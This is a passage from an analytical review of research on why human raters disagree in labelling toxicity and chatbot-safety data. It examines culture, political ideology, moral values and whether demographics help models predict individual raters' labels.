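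Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a lack of cultural diversity could cause developers to miss about 10 per cent of unsafe items. Their figure is actually the share of all items with enough ratings that only one quadrant flagged, added up across the quadrants. Leaving out one quadrant in D3CODE would lose between 0.3 and 6.5 per cent of the items, depending on the quadrant. A panel drawn from only one quadrant could miss more than 10 per cent, because it could also miss items that two or three other quadrants consider unsafe, which the figure excludes.

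### Language models as substitutes for raters

Recruiting raters from many cultures is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could replace them. They trained two models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on quadrants' judgements from D3CODE, CREHate and DICES-990, and asked two others, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini-3 Flash, to imitate raters from each quadrant. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" predictions that are correct with the share of unsafe items found. The models scored higher than a baseline that always answers "unsafe" on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. All four models are small, so larger ones might still be able to replace human raters.

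The researchers also tested whether models could find the items that most need raters from several cultures. They trained DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish culturally sensitive D3CODE comments from those that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71, compared with 0.67 for labelling everything sensitive, and only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant. If many of the "sensitive" labels were due to chance, no model could learn to predict them.

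Saakyan and colleagues nevertheless recommend triage when budgets are limited. But half of the test items were sensitive, compared with about a tenth of the full data set, so a larger share of flagged items would be false alarms in practice than in the test. Models trained on D3CODE also failed to identify sensitive items in the other two data sets. A developer would therefore first need to collect ratings from several cultures on similar items, which is the expense triage is meant to reduce.

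### Should developers recruit by culture?

Saakyan and colleagues recommend stratifying raters by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, even though cultural zones explain only about 5 per cent of the rater variance. They argue that values or rating habits predict a person's labels better but cost too much to measure, whereas asking where someone was born takes one question. They also prioritise avoiding false negatives, which are harmful items that a panel labels safe.

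The low share of variance is consistent with this argument if the label is a panel's average. In D3CODE, the average of 24 ratings from one zone would typically vary by about 0.25 points, depending on who took part. Recruiting the whole panel from the African-Islamic zone instead of the English-speaking zone would raise the average by 0.30 points. Culture would affect the result about as much as the choice of individuals, and more than that choice in a larger panel, where individuals have less influence on the average.

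A stronger objection is that quadrants represent culture crudely. They can combine countries that differ considerably, as Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge for the Confucian and Orthodox European zones. They also ignore differences between regions, religions and classes within a country. The World Values Survey lacks recent data for some countries, and the analysis had to leave out all 234 raters from the United Arab Emirates. A developer who knows each rater's country could balance the panel by country and avoid some of these problems.

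Crowdworkers may also differ from the rest of their country's population. In D3CODE, 74 per cent of the Ghanaian raters were 30 or younger and 4 per cent were over 50. All had joined an online survey panel and described their English as very good. Ghana's scores on the value map describe its whole population, so they may fit these raters poorly. The recommendation to stratify doesn't solve this, because stratified sampling requires a random sample within each group. Filling a quota for each quadrant with volunteers would recruit the same kind of young English speakers.

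Raters from one country can also know things that raters from another don't. In CREHate, most Australian, British and South African raters labelled a post with a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hate, but most Singaporean and American raters didn't, perhaps because they had never seen the word. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains questions with images, collected from six Asian countries and territories, that require such knowledge. One asks whether to give someone a clock, which is harmless in most places but taboo in Chinese culture because the Chinese phrase for it sounds like attending a funeral. Another is about packing an e-cigarette, which is illegal to bring into Singapore. Three local raters judged each chatbot reply in a sample. Three people are too few to show how opinion varies within a country, but they may be enough to notice a law or taboo that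 outsiders would miss.

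## Political ideology and moral values

Two raters of the same age, gender, ethnicity and country can hold opposite views on racism or free speech. If these views shape how people rate, a rater's beliefs should predict their labels better than their demographics do. This seems true of beliefs about an item's subject, but much less so of general moral values.

### Seven attitudes and three kinds of post

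In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, such as one asking why there is no white history month. Five were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The other five contained swearwords but no slurs, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

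After rating the posts, participants answered questions about seven attitudes. To measure racist beliefs, for example, the researchers asked how much participants agreed that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. The table shows how each attitude or attribute correlated with a participant's average rating. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

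| Attitude or attribute | Anti-Black posts, how racist | Share of variance | Swearing, how offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 33% | – |
| Belief that hate speech harms minorities | 0.53 | 28% | – |
| Support for free speech, even if offensive | −0.47 | 22% | – |
| Altruism (valuing equality and social justice) | 0.44 | 19% | – |
| Political conservatism | −0.44 | 19% | 0.17 |
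| Empathy | 0.29 | 8% | – |
| Traditionalism (valuing obedience and customs) | −0.24 | 6% | 0.25 |
| Language purism (disliking incorrect English) | −0.17 | 3% | 0.11 |
| Being a woman | 0.17 | 3% | – |
| Being Black | – | – | – |

Sap and colleagues report a gender gap of 0.34 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, or about 3% of the variance (the square of the correlation). Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), but not significantly more racist.

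These correlations use one average per participant, which avoids overstating the evidence. Averaging also removes much of the residual variance, so the shares of variance explained are larger than they would be for single ratings. With the invented variances from earlier (0.4 for strictness and 0.6 for the residual), 33 per cent of the variance in five-post averages would be about 17 per cent of the disagreement about one post and about 43 per cent of the variance in strictness towards such posts. The last figure is far more than the 5 per cent or so that age, gender and ethnicity usually explain.

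The sample may exaggerate these correlations. To recruit enough conservative and Black participants, Sap and colleagues invited both groups in the title of a screening survey and mentioned free speech or hate speech in some versions. People with strong opinions on these subjects were probably more likely to respond.

Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts less harshly than liberals did, but the swearing more harshly. They also tended to rate the posts in African American English as slightly more racist, though the correlation (0.08) was just short of significance. Because conservatives were stricter on some posts and more lenient on others, a model of raters' overall strictness would understate how much conservatism matters.

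A second study by Sap and colleagues was closer to an ordinary labelling project, with 571 posts and 173 raters. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters judged each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but conservatism no longer had a significant effect on these ratings. The anti-Black posts in the larger study were mostly political complaints, such as those about government benefits, which liberals and conservatives could be expected to judge differently. More openly hateful posts might divide them less. Conservatives in the second study did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Gender and race had no significant effect on ratings of any kind of post, though a sample of 173 raters would usually be too small to detect a correlation below about 0.15.

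### Which demographic gaps shrink

Sap and colleagues tested each attitude and attribute separately, but their published correlations are enough to estimate what would happen in a model with both. The effect of an attribute after adjusting for an attitude is

adjusted effect = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is the correlation between the attribute and the ratings, r₂ is the correlation between the attitude and the ratings, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the attribute and the attitude. Conservatism and racist beliefs have a correlation of 0.703, so the adjusted effect of conservatism is (−0.441 + 0.574 × 0.703) / (1 − 0.494), or about −0.07. The same calculation for gender and race gives:

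| Attribute | Rating of anti-Black posts | Effect alone | Effect after adjusting for racist beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political conservatism | Racist | −0.44 | −0.07 |
| Being a woman | Racist | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Being Black | Offensive | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The gap between Black and White participants disappears, the gender gap falls by nearly half, and conservatism loses most of its effect. With 641 participants, the remaining gender gap would probably still be statistically significant, but the remaining effect of conservatism would not.

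Race can still matter to how people rate such posts. Black participants scored lower on racist beliefs, perhaps because many had experienced discrimination. If so, these beliefs are one way race affects ratings, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect of race. A panel without Black raters would still find these posts less offensive on average, whatever the size of the adjusted effect. Racist beliefs are more useful than race for predicting one person's ratings, because many White participants also rejected such beliefs.

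### Care, purity and regional differences

Davani and colleagues measured values broader than attitudes to racism and hate speech by giving the D3CODE raters a questionnaire about moral foundations. Its 36 statements yield a score from 1 to 5 for each of six concerns: care (not harming others), equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation).

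The researchers then asked whether differences in these moral concerns explain why some regions find comments more offensive than others. The concerns left most of the regional differences unexplained. Only the effects through care and purity were significant, at an estimated −0.034 and −0.007 points, whereas the average ratings of the Arab region and the Sinosphere differ by 0.39 points. Raters with higher care scores gave harsher ratings in most regions but milder ones in the Sinosphere, which Davani and colleagues attribute to the unusual data from China.

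Davani and colleagues separated personal values from national ones by splitting each rater's care and purity scores into the country's average and the rater's distance from it. A rater one point above their country's average for care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference for purity was 0.05 points. Neither country average had a significant effect.

They conclude from this that moral values matter far more than geography. But the 39.5 per cent of the variance that their model attributes to individuals covers every difference between them, including how they use the scale. Care accounts for very little of it. If care scores within a country had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, they would contribute a variance of (0.14 × 0.7)², or about 0.01, which is roughly 2 per cent of the rater variance of 0.43 that Saakyan and colleagues estimated for D3CODE.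 Even with a standard deviation of one point, care would explain less than 5 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for country and region together.

The data also can't show that a country's moral climate matters less than a person's own values. The estimate for a country's average care score was 0.27, larger than the 0.14 for individuals, but with only 21 countries it was too imprecise to be significant (p = 0.087, 95 per cent interval about −0.04 to 0.58).

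Raters completed the questionnaire and rated the comments in the same session, so someone who tends to choose high numbers on any scale would score high on care and rate comments as more offensive. This tendency probably isn't the whole explanation, since it should have produced similar results for all six concerns.

### Effects that survive alongside many others

Maurer and colleagues reanalysed D3CODE and two other data sets with the method they used for POPQUORN. This strict method counts only fairly large and certain effects.

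The D3CODE raters were split randomly into two halves of about 2,150 people, and the model was fitted to each. Care was the only attribute or feature whose overall effect held in both halves. The effect of purity did not, which is unsurprising because it was about a third as large. About 40 per cent of the effects that held were interactions between harsh language and raters' attributes. One suggested that women respond more strongly than men to slurs related to prostitution. Other interactions combined several attributes of the rater. For example, valuing equality had a different effect in China than elsewhere.

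Only about half of the effects that survived in either half of the sample survived in both. Maurer and colleagues take the effects that survived in only one as a sign of variation within groups, but one would expect a similar result even if every effect were real. If each effect had a two-thirds chance of surviving in each half, about half of those that survived at all would survive in both. Both halves also used the same comments and recruitment, so even the replicated effects may not hold for other content or raters.

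In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no rater attribute, including ideology, retained an effect of its own, but ideology did matter in combination with age. Older conservatives gave milder ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave harsher ratings than younger liberals. The age gap was widest at the political extremes.

Maurer and colleagues found no overall effect of ideology, but this doesn't contradict the results of Sap and colleagues. The corpus contains comments about many target groups, and liberals may judge comments about some targets more harshly but not others. The model by Maurer and colleagues had no term for the target, so it couldn't detect such a pattern. Sachdeva and colleagues found clear ideological differences in the same corpus when they compared comments targeting Black people with comments targeting white people.

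Maurer and colleagues analysed three random subsets of the Kumar data, together about 16 per cent of it. The only overall effects that remained in all three were those of a rater's answers to two questions about the same comment: whether they were fine with seeing it, and whether the site should remove it. Effects of general attitudes remained only in combination with other factors, and only in some subsets. For instance, the link between wanting a comment removed and calling it toxic depended on how important religion was to the rater.

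### When an attitude nearly restates the rating

People who want a comment removed also call it toxic, which is unsurprising because the two answers measure nearly the same reaction. One can therefore predict the other without explaining why the person objected. A developer also can't use such an answer to recruit raters, because they give it only after reading the comment.

Including these answers in a model can also hide other causes. Suppose that LGBTQ+ raters take more offence at a comment and therefore both call it toxic and want it removed. Once the model includes the removal answer, LGBTQ+ status explains little of their higher toxicity rating. Similarly, a slur makes people want a comment removed, so the removal answer already reflects much of the slur's effect. This may be why wording features had so little effect in these models, although they made up most of the surviving effects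 in POPQUORN and the hate-speech corpus. It may also be why LGBTQ+ status dropped out here, when Kumar and colleagues had found a ratio of 1.64.

The problem is even clearer in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021), in which 170 raters judged hate speech using a detailed questionnaire. Raters said whether they agreed with statements such as "This post shows bigotry". Their answers describe a judgement in more detail than a single label does, which can help show what two raters disagree about. But the answers should not count as evidence that a separate trait of the rater caused the judgement.

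The scales that Sap and colleagues used are less circular because they don't mention the posts, but some overlap with them in content. The racist-beliefs scale includes the statement that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve, and one of the anti-Black posts is a complaint about not getting government benefits "just for being white". Anyone who agrees with the statement probably agrees with much of the post and will hesitate to call it racist. Participants also completed the scales after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to match their ratings. For the smaller study, the researchers kept only the question for each attitude that had correlated best with ratings in the larger study. This shortened the questionnaire but favoured the questions most similar to the rating itself.

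In the first table, the attitudes closest to the subject of the posts are generally the best predictors. Racist beliefs explain 33 per cent of the variance, empathy 8 per cent and traditionalism 6 per cent. Altruism is a partial exception at 19 per cent, but the researchers measured it by how much participants valued equality and social justice, which have strong political associations in the United States. D3CODE measured care with a general questionnaire and tested it on varied comments, and there it explains only about 2 per cent of the rater variance.

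Part of that contrast arises because people's views on racism are relevant to posts about race. A fairer test would measure attitudes weeks before the rating task, with questions that don't resemble the items being rated, and then predict ratings of many kinds of content. Until someone runs that test, the 33 per cent is better read as an upper estimate for attitudes and posts on closely matched topics than as the general contribution of beliefs.

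### Can demographics stand in for values?

If age, gender and country largely determined people's values, developers could use demographic attributes instead of a questionnaire. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) provide a test of this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, using IndieValueCatalog, a data set made from the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people. They turned the survey's 253 questions on values into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". Language models then predicted which statements a person had chosen, using either demographic information or the person's answers to other questions. The accuracies below are for the simpler version of the task, which groups similar answers together.

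| Prediction method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 45% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65% |
| GPT-4o, given demographics | 60% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's answers | 63% |
| Small model trained on demographics | 67% |
| Small model trained on the person's answers | 73% |

GPT-4o did worse than choosing the most common answer, so its results mainly show the limits of a 2024 model without training on the survey. The small models are more informative. Compared with choosing the most common answer, demographics raised their accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and a person's other answers raised it by about 8.5. Demographics therefore help to predict values, but they miss much of what a person's own answers show.

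This comparison somewhat favours the answers because many survey questions cover related subjects, so knowing someone's view on one religious question makes it easier to guess their view on another. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy, not variance, so the results can't be converted into a share of disagreement among raters. The results still make it unlikely that a panel balanced on demographics would automatically contain a balanced range of values.

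Moral judgements outside content moderation also vary a great deal between individuals. *Does it matter who harmed whom?* models how people in six countries judged the moral wrongness of acts of physical harm. Country and the circumstances of the harm together explained 13.3 per cent of the variance, and a baseline for each participant explained a further 27.5 per cent. Even if country explained all of the 13.3 per cent, it would account for only about a third of the differences between people. Adding political ideology didn't improve the model. Liberals and conservatives probably agree more about hitting someone than about posts on race, so ideology may be a useful predictor only for politically disputed content.

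### Is ideology a group or an individual source?

It makes sense to count political ideology as a group source of disagreement because people who describe themselves as conservative share a recorded attribute, just as people in the same age band do. A developer can ask about it in one question and recruit equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. Researchers routinely treat religion as demographic, even though people choose it, can change it, and differ widely in it within every age band and ethnicity. The same is true of politics, so excluding political ideology for those reasons would be inconsistent.

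Scores on moral or attitude questionnaires are better classed as individual than demographic sources of disagreement. Six moral foundation scores give nearly every rater a different profile, and any cutoff between "high" and "low" scores on the care foundation is arbitrary. The scores still reflect traits stable enough to measure, so the variance they explain reflects differences between individuals rather than group membership or noise.

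The share of variance a study attributes to group membership can depend heavily on whether it counts ideology as a group attribute. In the larger study by Sap and colleagues, gender explains about 3 per cent of the variance in how racist participants considered the anti-Black posts. Ideology, which was uncorrelated with gender, explains another 19 per cent, bringing the total to about 22 per cent.

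Saakyan and colleagues attributed an average of about 5 per cent of the variation to demographics, which covered age, gender and ethnicity but not ideology. Any effect of ideology that doesn't overlap with those attributes is part of the other 95 per cent, where it looks like individual variation. Adding ideology to their models would raise the share attributed to groups by an amount that depends on the content. The increase could be large for posts about race and close to zero for a mix of items in which liberals judge some more harshly and conservatives others.

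## Predicting a rater's labels from demographics

Checking whether demographics help predict people's ratings is a more practical test than measuring the share of variance that demographics explain. Researchers train a language model on some of the ratings, with and without the raters' demographics, and compare its errors on the rest.

### What the model knows about the rater

An experiment compares four versions of the model. The first is given only the text of the comment. The second also gets the rater's attributes, such as "a woman, 55 to 64 years old". The third gets the text and an arbitrary identifier for the rater, such as "rater 42", and the fourth gets the text, the attributes and the identifier.

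If a rater appears in the training data, the model can learn how that person tends to rate. The rater's age, gender and ethnicity are the same for every comment, so any effect they have is already part of what the model learns about that rater. Adding demographics should help only if the model has too few of the rater's labels to learn from.

The invented variances from earlier show how few ratings are enough. Suppose that strictness has a variance of 0.4 and the residual a variance of 0.6, that demographics explain 5 per cent of the rater variance, and that the model knows each comment's baseline exactly. The best possible predictions would then have these errors:

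| What the model knows about the rater | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Demographics | 0.98 |
| One earlier rating | 0.84 |
| 20 earlier ratings | 0.63 |
| 20 earlier ratings and demographics | 0.63 |

A single earlier rating is worth about eight times as much as the demographics, and after 20 ratings the demographics add practically nothing.

Labels are hardest to predict for a rater who never appears in the training data. An identifier is useless for such a rater, and demographics may be the only personal information available. To test this case, researchers have to split the data by rater, so that nobody in the test set contributed to the training set. Many studies split by comment instead, so the test comments are new but most of the raters are not. If demographics improve predictions under that split, the model may have learned either how groups such as women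 rate or how particular raters do.

### Group layers on the Kumar data

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics improve a model's predictions for raters who are already in its training data. They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the Kumar data and simplified them to "toxic" or "not toxic". Their basic model encodes each comment with RoBERTa, a language model shared by all raters, then passes the result through a separate layer for each rater. To add demographics, they inserted another layer shared by all raters in a group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34.

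An extra layer can improve a model simply by making it larger. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore trained a third version with raters assigned to groups at random. If demographics matter, the model with real groups should score higher than the one with random groups. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "toxic" and "not toxic", multiplied by 100.

| Raters | Rater layers only | With real groups | With random groups |
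|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

None of the differences between the versions is significant, and the same is true for education and sexual orientation. The small gains for the youngest raters seem to come from the extra layer, since they also appeared with random groups.

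Demographics had little chance to improve predictions in this design. Each rater had their own layer, trained on about 17 ratings on average, and anything the model learned about a group had to pass through that layer. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested one attribute at a time, so the model could not learn, for example, that education matters differently for women and men. They expected demographics to help more with comments about the raters' own groups.

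### When a profile works as a name

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on five tasks. They gave it each rater's age, gender, race and education in combination, as text, and tested it on new raters as well as known ones.

| Task | Raters | Raters in the test with unseen raters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 261 | 53 |
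| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 262 | 53 |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 506 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES-350) | 123 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,481 | 297 |

For raters seen in training, demographic attributes improved the predictions slightly on every task, but rater identifiers improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the identifier alone. Even the best scores were moderate, with a macro F1 of around 0.5 or below. For unseen raters, attributes brought almost no improvement over the text alone.

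The safety result probably overstates how useful the identifiers are. The training, tuning and test sets add up to all 123 raters, so they seem to include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded for poor work. Some of those 19 gave every conversation the same label, which is very easy to predict from a rater's identifier.

If attributes help with known raters but not with new ones, the model may be using them to identify individual raters. The POPQUORN offensiveness raters included 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one non-binary white person aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, whom those attributes were enough to identify. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore compared raters who had a unique combination of attributes with raters who had one of the most common combinations. Adding attributes clearly improved predictions for the first group but made no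 consistent difference for the second. They conclude that most of the gain came from learning individual raters' behaviour, and warn against using language models to imitate how particular social groups perceive text.

People with rare profiles might also have had more unusual experiences, which could affect their ratings more strongly. *Beyond Demographics* raises this possibility but considers it less likely, because identifiers improved the predictions even more than attributes did. If only one person in the data has a given profile, nobody can test this explanation on other raters who share it.

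### Why a real gap barely improves prediction

Demographic groups can differ reliably in strictness even if demographics don't noticeably improve predictions. If the invented gap of 0.28 points were between women and men, with 1,000 raters in each group, it would be about ten standard errors from zero. But within each group, ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of about 0.99 points, more than three times the gap. A randomly chosen woman would rate the same comment more strictly than a randomly chosen man about 58 per cent of the time.

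Suppose the average rating of a comment is 2.2 and women rate more strictly than men. The best guess is then 2.34 for a woman and 2.06 for a man. If the model has to choose a whole number, it predicts 2 for both. Across all comments, knowing the rater's gender would reduce the typical error by about 1 per cent.

An experiment with a few dozen test raters is unlikely to detect such a small improvement. The model also has to estimate the gap from its training data. With all 262 POPQUORN raters, the standard error of the gap between Black and Asian raters was 0.16 points, nearly as large as the gap itself, and a model trained on 183 of them can't estimate it any better. The results for unseen raters are therefore good evidence against large demographic effects but can't exclude small ones.

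Orlikowski and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They cite an analysis by Hu and Collier (2024) in which raters' characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in every data set examined, including three of the five that Orlikowski and colleagues used. Small demographic effects may explain the null result better than any inability of language models to learn them.

### A network that sorts raters by demographics

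According to *Beyond Demographics*, however, Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that adding demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding rater identifiers made them worse than using the text alone. An identifier carries at least as much information about a known rater as their demographics do, so the model probably failed to learn individual habits from the ratings it had. Attributes that many raters share would have been easier to learn.

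Xu and colleagues built DEM-MoE to learn group differences. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several small networks and a gate that selects two or three of them for each rating. Different networks are meant to specialise in different demographic groups. Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models on the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. In the table, a profile is a combination of all the recorded attributes.

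| Data set | Raters | Profiles | Raters per profile | Overlap between training and test raters | DEM-MoE's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar) | 17,172 | 2,523 | 6.8 | 40% | Lowest for every attribute |
| Offensiveness | 262 | 177 | 1.5 | 92% | Lowest except by race |
| Doctors' communication | 589 | 478 | 1.2 | 87% | Lowest except by gender |
| Politeness | 506 | 293 | 1.7 | 91% | Tied for lowest by gender and education |
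| Safety (DICES-350) | 123 | 48 | 2.6 | 85% | Higher than a fine-tuned Llama model |

In four of the five data sets there are fewer than three raters per profile, and most test raters also appear in the training data. A typical rater of doctors' communication has a unique profile, which includes trust in doctors and how often the person sees one. DEM-MoE can identify raters without the profile, because its input also contains a set of numbers learned for each rater. The gate receives those numbers too, so it can sort raters by individual habits as well as demographics.

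Comparing DEM-MoE with other models doesn't show whether demographics helped. Jury Learning, one of the five models it was compared with, also uses the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographics, yet it did much worse on toxicity, so the difference must come from how the two models process the information. Isolating the effect of demographics would require retraining DEM-MoE with the attributes shuffled among raters, as in the 2023 experiment with group layers.

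The toxicity result is the most favourable to demographics. Most test raters in that data set were new, and the model gave all new raters the same individual numbers, so it could distinguish them only by their demographics. Xu and colleagues also report separate results for seen and unseen raters, but they first averaged the ratings of each comment. On that measure, DEM-MoE performed about as well as the other models on toxicity. Averaging over several raters hides most of what demographics could contribute to predicting one person's ratings, so it remains unclear whether demographics help predict individual ratings in this data set.

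### Pulling similar raters together

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that earlier work failed because it used single attributes and gave each rater a separate layer with too little data to train it. Their model turns all of a rater's attributes into a list of numbers. Training moves two raters' numbers closer together when the raters give a comment the same label, and further apart when they disagree. The model combines these numbers with the comment's text to predict the rater's label.

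The model was tested on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the Kumar data, with three programs for converting text into numbers. Scores are F1 for the "hate" or "toxic" label.

| Text encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
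| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The main results, which use Sentence-BERT, show a large apparent gain from demographics over unusually poor text-only scores. For comparison, labelling every comment as hate would give an F1 of about 0.60, and labelling every comment as toxic about 0.62. With the other two encoders, the gain on hate speech shrinks to about 0.01, which is within the variation between training runs. Two simpler ways of adding demographics did worse there than using the text alone.

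On toxicity, a gain of 0.03 to 0.04 remains, which is too large to be variation between runs. The model with demographics was right more often when it predicted "toxic", and it found about as many of the toxic ratings as the text-only model did. Some of the gain may come from the training labels rather than the demographics, because Zhang and Çöltekin trained the text-only model on majority labels and the model with demographics on individual ratings. A text-only model trained on individual ratings would have been a fairer comparison.

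The data were split by comment, and the hate-speech test set contains at most one rater whom the model hadn't seen in training. Eight levels of education, six age bands and three genders alone make 144 combinations. Raters' profiles also included political ideology, race, sexuality and income, so many of the 2,316 raters probably had a unique profile. Zhang and Çöltekin didn't compare their model with one that learns a set of numbers for each rater, so the experiment can't separate the effect of demographic patterns on the model's predictions from the effect of recognising individual raters.

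Recognition may not fully explain the gain, however, because it persisted on toxicity, where about a third of the raters in the test were new to the model. The attributes in that data set included political ideology and the importance of religion, and the importance of religion was more closely associated with strictness than age, gender and minority status together. The gain could therefore be real but be little evidence that demographics in the narrower sense, such as age and gender, help predict a rater's labels.

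Zhang and Çöltekin also find that raters whose numbers are close together have the same level of education 2.6 to 2.9 times as often as expected by chance. They take this as a sign that education is strongly associated with raters' perspectives. But the model calculates those numbers from raters' attributes, so raters with similar attributes would tend to have similar numbers even if their ratings were random.

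### Guessed demographics

A model may not need a rater's true demographics if other information about the rater already captures what demographics would add. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the Kumar data. Besides demographics, it used raters' earlier ratings and their answers to survey questions, such as whether they had been a target of toxic comments and whether they considered such comments a problem. A separate model predicted each rater's demographics from these ratings and answers.

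The researchers prompted two language models, Mistral and GPT-3.5, without training them on the ratings. They also trained prediction networks on top of two OpenAI embedding models, which convert text into numbers. The table gives the average error in points on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Information used | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Smaller embedding model | Larger embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
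| Text and demographics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Text and earlier ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Text, earlier ratings and survey | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| The same, with guessed demographics | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The same, with true demographics | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

For three of the four models, guessed demographics worked almost as well as true ones, and leaving demographics out worked just as well as using the guesses. The more likely explanation is that demographics of any kind added very little once the model had a rater's earlier ratings and survey answers. Jaggi and colleagues suggest instead that the survey answers already capture the relevant demographic information, which is harder to believe because the guesses were often wrong. They were right about gender 63 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for always guessing the more common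 gender. For LGBT status they were right 38 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

The larger embedding model is an exception. True demographics reduced its error from 0.69 to 0.61, while guessed ones reduced it only to 0.66. But this model behaved erratically. Adding the survey answers to the earlier ratings raised its error from 0.66 to 0.69, even though more information should not make a well-trained model worse. The true demographics may also have helped it identify individual raters.

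Mistral and GPT-3.5 couldn't recognise any rater from training, yet demographics alone still lowered their errors by 0.02 points, or about 2.5 per cent, which may be a small but real benefit. The rater's earlier ratings lowered the errors by 0.05 and 0.06 points, so they were again more useful than demographics.

### Asking a language model to play a rater

Prompting with a persona means telling a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman in her thirties. This method needs no ratings, but its results for individual raters are inconsistent. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski et al.) found that personas mostly made no difference to the predictions of a Llama 3 8B not trained on the ratings, or slightly worsened them, except on politeness, where macro F1 rose by about 3 points. With the 70-billion-parameter version, personas slightly improved predictions on three tasks and worsened them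 on two.

Xu and colleagues are more optimistic. Their best persona-prompted model had a smaller error than a baseline that always predicts the average rating in three of five data sets, and a larger error in the other two. However, the baseline ignores the comment being rated, so a model could beat it by using the text alone. Comparing the same model with and without a persona would show whether the demographics improved its predictions.

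*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts how people in a country divide over a survey question, rather than how each individual answers. The method builds demographic groups from public statistics, generates several viewpoints within each group and averages the resulting answers. Its predictions were 8 to 26 per cent closer to the real divisions than those of an earlier method that generates one answer distribution per community. This task is easier than predicting a rater's labels, because the method doesn't have to identify who holds which opinion. Weighting groups by their estimated share of the population worked slightly worse than counting them equally, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to larger errors in the groups with the most weight.

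## What the individual remainder consists of

Age, gender and ethnicity leave most of the variation between raters unexplained, and they barely improve predictions of one person's labels. Personal moral conviction may not account for everything that remains. Suppose a rater calls a chatbot's reply unsafe when most people of her age, gender and ethnicity call it safe. Her moral views could explain this if she is strict about everything or has a lasting objection to this particular subject. But the label could also have causes unrelated to her moral views. She may have misread the instructions and judged the whole conversation instead of only the reply, or she may be tired and would answer "safe" tomorrow.

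### Level, pattern and occasion

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein ask why professionals such as judges and insurance underwriters disagree about the same case. Three of their terms also apply to raters. Level noise is the difference in average harshness between judges, which corresponds to strictness. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases, as when a generally lenient judge is harsh on drug offences. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times.

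Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call all of this variation "noise" because they write about judgements on which professionals ought to agree. Raters judging a joke about religion needn't agree, so a lasting difference between them isn't necessarily an error.

None of these terms isolates differences in how raters read the instructions. In DICES, where users were trying to provoke the chatbot, a rater who mistakenly judges the whole conversation will look strict. If only some users were offensive, the same mistake will look like a personal reaction to those conversations.

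To separate lasting reactions from occasion noise, we can split the residual of the earlier model into two terms:

H_ijt = β₀ + u_i + v_j + w_ij + e_ijt

Here w_ij is rater i's lasting reaction to item j, and e_ijt is whatever is specific to occasion t. If the rater sees the item again, only e_ijt changes, so any change in the rating is occasion noise.

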